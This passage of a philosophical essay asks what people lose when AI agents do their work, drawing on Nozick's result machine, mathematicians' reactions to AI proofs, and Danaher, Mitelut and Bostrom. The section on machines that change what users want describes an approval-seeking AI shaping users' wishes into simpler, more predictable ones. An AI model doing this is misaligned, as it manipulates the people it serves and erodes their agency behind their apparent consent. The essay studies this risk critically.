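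Bramble's argument is about the tank, and it loses some force when applied to the result machine. Suppose a man has no wish to do anything himself. He lives among his friends, knows what the machine does, and is content to watch his books and his garden appear. Many people would say he is making a mistake, but they would say it less confidently than about the man in the tank, who is wrong about nearly everything in his life. The desire theorist could reasonably reply that the man with the result machine is just unusual.

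The transformation machine makes things harder for the desire theorist. The novelist could first use it to remove her wish to write her own books, and then let the result machine write them. None of her later desires would go unsatisfied. If this still seems a bad choice, the desire theorist can say that the novelist's present wish to write counts against it, even though she will soon lose that wish. But the novelist can also ask whether the wish is worth keeping, and telling her that she has it doesn't answer that question.

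## AI systems that do things for people

AI agents now do some of what a result machine would do, though nobody has built such a machine. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user with little supervision, such as writing a program, planning a trip or proving a theorem. How much users lose by using an agent depends partly on how closely the agent resembles Nozick's machine.

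### How an agent differs from the result machine

The result machine works from what you would have done, while an agent works from what you ask for. Suppose the novelist asks an agent for a ghost story set in a lighthouse, rejects two drafts and has it change the ending. She has made several choices, while the result machine only requires her to switch it on. But the agent's book is less her own, because the result machine gives her the sentences she would have written and she has little influence on the agent's sentences.

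An agent can also produce results that its user could not produce alone. Thompson (2026) reports in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* that Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China, used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. With Nozick's devices, someone with no gift for mathematics would have to use the transformation machine before the result machine could produce such a solution, but AI lets people skip that step.

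Agents make mistakes. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes how he checks the language models he uses a good deal in his research. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. This takes judgement, so an unreliable agent leaves its user with something to do. That is little consolation, because there will be less to check as the models improve, and nobody would want more errors just to have something to do.

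Idrissi has also started work on ideas he had been noting down and putting off for years. Nozick doesn't say what the user of the result machine does with her free time, but she could likewise spend it on something she would rather do herself. It is harder to say where to stop delegating. Idrissi sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma, a minor step in an argument, but not the main theorem.

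The most important difference is that people who refuse AI still live among people who use it, whereas someone who turns down the result machine can go on writing as before. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, says he will not use AI and will "die on that hill", but his refusal can't stop an AI company from solving the problem he is working on.

Frischmann and Selinger raise a similar point about the experience machine in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*. They observe that because people in Nozick's story choose whether to plug in, the question is limited to one person's choice about their own life. So they imagine a smart environment with no plug, which covers the Earth and keeps everyone as happy as possible, and ask whether anyone should build it. Their point applies at least as well to AI agents. For example, a mathematician who decides not to use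 AI still has to live in a world where AI proves theorems.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had £1 million from a British research council to spend five years formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that one of its models had formalized a complete proof in 11 days. The model needed only limited human guidance, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026).

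Buzzard ran the code through a checker and found that it worked. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he congratulates Anthropic and explains why he still has a job. Anthropic's proof follows a 1995 exposition, whereas he is formalizing a more modern one. He also promised his funder that he would add to the shared library of Lean, the language both projects use, and create a document that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will do that.

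A result machine built for Buzzard would have delivered all of this, but he doesn't seem to regret that Anthropic beat him to part of it. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was sound, and is excited instead that machines may soon check newer research that he trusts less. People who mainly want something done lose little when somebody else does it, and Buzzard seems to be one of them, at least in this project.

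Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, is closer to a user of the result machine, because he has relied heavily on AI in a few of his papers. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, he writes that those papers have made him far less happy than struggling with a problem for months or suddenly finding a beautiful idea himself. He can enjoy discovering something that turns out to be known already, but he is happier when it seems new.

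A hedonist can accept all of this, since Sadhukhan reports a loss of happiness. To test Nozick's view, we would have to imagine a pill that made an AI-assisted paper feel as good as a discovery of his own, and ask whether he would still mind. He doesn't consider this question, though he says he misses something important about "the journey". He also discloses that ChatGPT helped him organize and draft the essay. This needn't be hypocrisy, because someone can care a great deal about finding proofs himself without much minding help with his writing.

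Graeme Archer (2026) is more optimistic. He points out that recordings of Bach don't stop piano students from practising Bach, and expects people to go on doing algebra for themselves when machines do it just as well. He is probably right about algebra, but research is different because researchers, unlike pianists, are trying to be the first to do something. Sadhukhan notes that stronger mathematicians could always have solved his problems but never had time for all of them, which left some for everyone else. AI may leave fewer. A mathematician could still enjoy working out a proof, but would add less that was new to the world, the kind of value Nozick later called originative.

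People have done this to one another on a smaller scale. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis recalls announcing his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of a slide and never writing out the proof. He hoped that some bright young mathematician would develop it. He later realized that claiming the result had removed the incentive for anyone to write it up.

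Other mathematicians have taken the change much harder than Buzzard. After OpenAI released a batch of results in October, Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, said the company had "annihilated" his field of research. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes predicts that others will add to his theorems, and Strogatz feels as though Archimedes were writing to people like him. For Strogatz, mathematics is what Nozick calls a joint activity. The result machine would at least make his contribution for him, whereas AI makes its own contributions and may leave him with none to make.

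One common reply is that theorems were never the goal of mathematics. Bessis quotes William Thurston, who said the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". Buzzard discusses this view in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a later post on Xena. He reports an example from Scholze about elliptic curves, a kind of equation that number theorists study. When Elkies and Klagsbrun found a record-breaking curve, they explained it geometrically. The two curves that have since broken their record came with only equations, and Scholze says we learned nothing from them.

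This complaint is about an incomplete result, and a better AI could address it by explaining its proofs. But the AI couldn't understand them for anyone else. Understanding is a change in the person who understands, so only the transformation machine could supply it, out of Nozick's two later machines. Sadhukhan worries that a school student may soon be able to obtain a first-rate paper and understand almost none of it. Either the result machine or an AI agent could leave someone in that position.

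### When delegation does harm

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher John Danaher examines the charge that handing mental tasks to AI makes our lives worse. He never mentions Nozick, but one of his worries is close to the one about the result machine. He says AI threatens to "sever the link" between what we choose and what happens around us. He imagines telling his partner that he has done the vacuuming when in fact a robot did it. He wouldn't be entitled to feel proud, since at most he would be responsible for buying and using the robot.

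Danaher's description of the link isn't quite right. The floor is clean because he wanted it clean, so his choice still makes a difference. The robot removes the connection between the clean floor and any work of his, and the result machine does the same. He doesn't think this matters much for vacuuming, where it may be sensible to save one's energy for something better.

He gives more space to the claim that AI weakens our minds, which he takes from the writer Nicholas Carr. The claim rests partly on experiments by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues, who had people solve a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Some used software that showed which moves the rules allowed, and they were quicker at first. Those without this help later solved the puzzle more efficiently, with fewer wrong moves, and eight months afterwards they remembered better how to do it.

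Danaher accepts that people get worse at what they stop doing, but he asks whether the lost skill was worth keeping. His bank's software now tracks his spending, so he no longer tries to, and he saves more money. He also cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir suggesting that being short of money takes up so much attention that people do worse at other mental tasks. An assistant that took over part of this mental load could help them think more clearly.

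The puzzle experiments support an objection based on the software's consequences. That objection would not apply if the software left people just as skilled, or if they could be certain of always having it. Nozick's objection still would, because his machine never fails and its user never needs the skills she has lost. No experiment on skill could settle whether he is right. An experiment could show whether people mind having things done for them when they lose no skill, but not whether they are right to mind.

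Danaher advises avoiding AI help when a task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability would be widespread, and the practical benefits are slight. Nozick's concern applies whenever the first condition is met. Danaher also judges whether a task is valuable in itself partly by whether people find it rewarding. He didn't enjoy budgeting, so he concludes that he lost nothing by giving it up. That is reasonable for budgeting, but people often want to do things themselves even when they don't enjoy them. Hardly anyone enjoys writing to a friend whose husband has died, but most people would be ashamed to leave it to an assistant.

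Danaher comes closer to Nozick when he discusses apps that send affectionate messages to a partner. The philosopher Evan Selinger objects that such a message may be valuable because the sender is thinking of you at that moment. The message would then be another result that includes the person's own act. Danaher calls this about as close as anyone will get to an objection in principle, but he limits it to messages of this kind. If your partner only wants to know that you have arrived safely, your phone can send the text.

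Danaher also asks why answering "I love you" with the same words out of habit, without thinking, as people often do, is any better than letting an app reply. One possible answer is that the habit comes from years of saying the words and meaning them, just as a violinist's effortless playing comes from years of practice, while the app's owner only had to install it. But this answer doesn't help someone who picked up the habit without ever meaning the words.

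### When the machine changes what you want

The result machine does not change its user, but AI systems influence theirs. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this influence makes even an obedient AI dangerous. Researchers commonly call an AI safe if it does what people intend, but people's intentions depend on what happens to them, including what an AI recommends. A system that aims for people's approval can get it by serving their existing wishes or by gradually making those wishes simpler and easier to predict.

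The paper defines agency as the future availability of worthwhile goals that a person is able to achieve. Each goal g has a score f(g), which reflects how much it would contribute to the person's well-being and how capable the person is of reaching it. A person's agency is the sum of the scores:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

An AI aligned with intent chooses the action it expects the person to rate most highly, given what the person wants. Mitelut and colleagues would add a separate term for the action's effect on the future agency of the user and other people. If an action lowers a goal's score, this term multiplies the new score by a penalty factor. They want to prevent a large gain on one goal from justifying the complete loss of another.

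As written, the penalty fails in that case. Suppose a woman has two goals, each with a score of 5, and an action raises one score to 12 but makes the other goal impossible. The impossible goal presumably scores 0, and multiplying 0 by a penalty factor still gives 0. Her total therefore rises from 10 to 12, as if she had become freer. Penalizing the size of the drop would fix the formula, so this is not a serious problem for the verbal argument.

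The paper also simulates people who receive recommendations from a truthful AI that doesn't coerce them. The recommendations slightly changed how much these people valued each option. Their goals could shift drastically even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were simple learning programs, so the simulation shows how people could lose options but not how often they do.

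This is a different loss from the one Nozick describes. The novelist with a result machine can still write her book herself, so her agency in the sense of Mitelut and colleagues hasn't fallen. It may have risen, because the machine gives her time for other goals. In a footnote, they allow that an AI that selected people's goals for them might be safer and do more for their well-being. On Nozick's view, that would be worse than letting a machine write your novels, because the AI would also be choosing what you live for.

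The two concerns combine if a result machine can influence its user. The easiest way for it to produce everything she would is to turn her into someone who would produce very little. Frischmann and Selinger expect something similar in their world without a plug, where the cheapest way to make billions of people happy may be to lower their expectations. Each user would get what she wanted and have no reason to complain.

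### What would be left to do

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that we should welcome the automation of work, because work is bad for most people most of the time, but that automating the rest of life threatens our well-being. Among other things, such automation of the rest of life blocks achievement and turns people into "moral patients", passive in much the way Sen describes.

Danaher considers two ways out. People could merge with machines to keep up with them, which he thinks is risky and less attractive than it looks, or they could retreat into virtual worlds, which he prefers. The second proposal needn't have the faults of Nozick's tank, though it sounds similar. If people in a virtual world know where they are, make their own choices and play against each other, they really do win and lose their games. Nozick thought we want both to act and to change the world. These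 players would satisfy the first want but have little effect outside the game, and the user of the result machine satisfies only the second.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" world, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that this goes well beyond the end of paid work. Tiny robots could keep your body fit while you slept, and an AI could edit new knowledge into your brain, so there would be no practical reason to exercise or study. Bostrom's world therefore contains something like both of Nozick's later machines.

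He is fairly optimistic about living there. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he suggests different purposes for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Those who object only to artificial bliss can spend their time on art or drinking tea. Those who want a chance of failure can take up sports and games. For those who insist on making a difference to somebody, one person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest, though the reviewer finds this a little gimmicky.

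People with the strictest standards for what counts as a purpose would still have religious ritual and duties to the dead. If your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, a robot can't do it for you. The Independent mentions another of Bostrom's examples, a gift that you make by hand for someone you love. Even a perfect result machine couldn't fulfill these purposes for you, because your own act is part of the result. But there may not be enough of them to fill a life, particularly for someone who wanted to cure diseases.

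Bostrom replies to that person that a life may not need to produce anything good to be meaningful. He discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whose theory requires this, and suggests that loving and appreciating the good things that exist could be enough. Hammerton finds the suggestion plausible but says that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. The suggestion also leaves unmet the wish behind the result machine, which is to make a difference in the world.

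Astral Codex Ten prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, that there could be places where people go to live without the machines' help. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would really die. The reviewer asks what should happen if the injured climber calls out to be saved. Always rescuing people who ask would mean the danger was never real, but not always rescuing them would mean that people die for the sake of a more meaningful climb.
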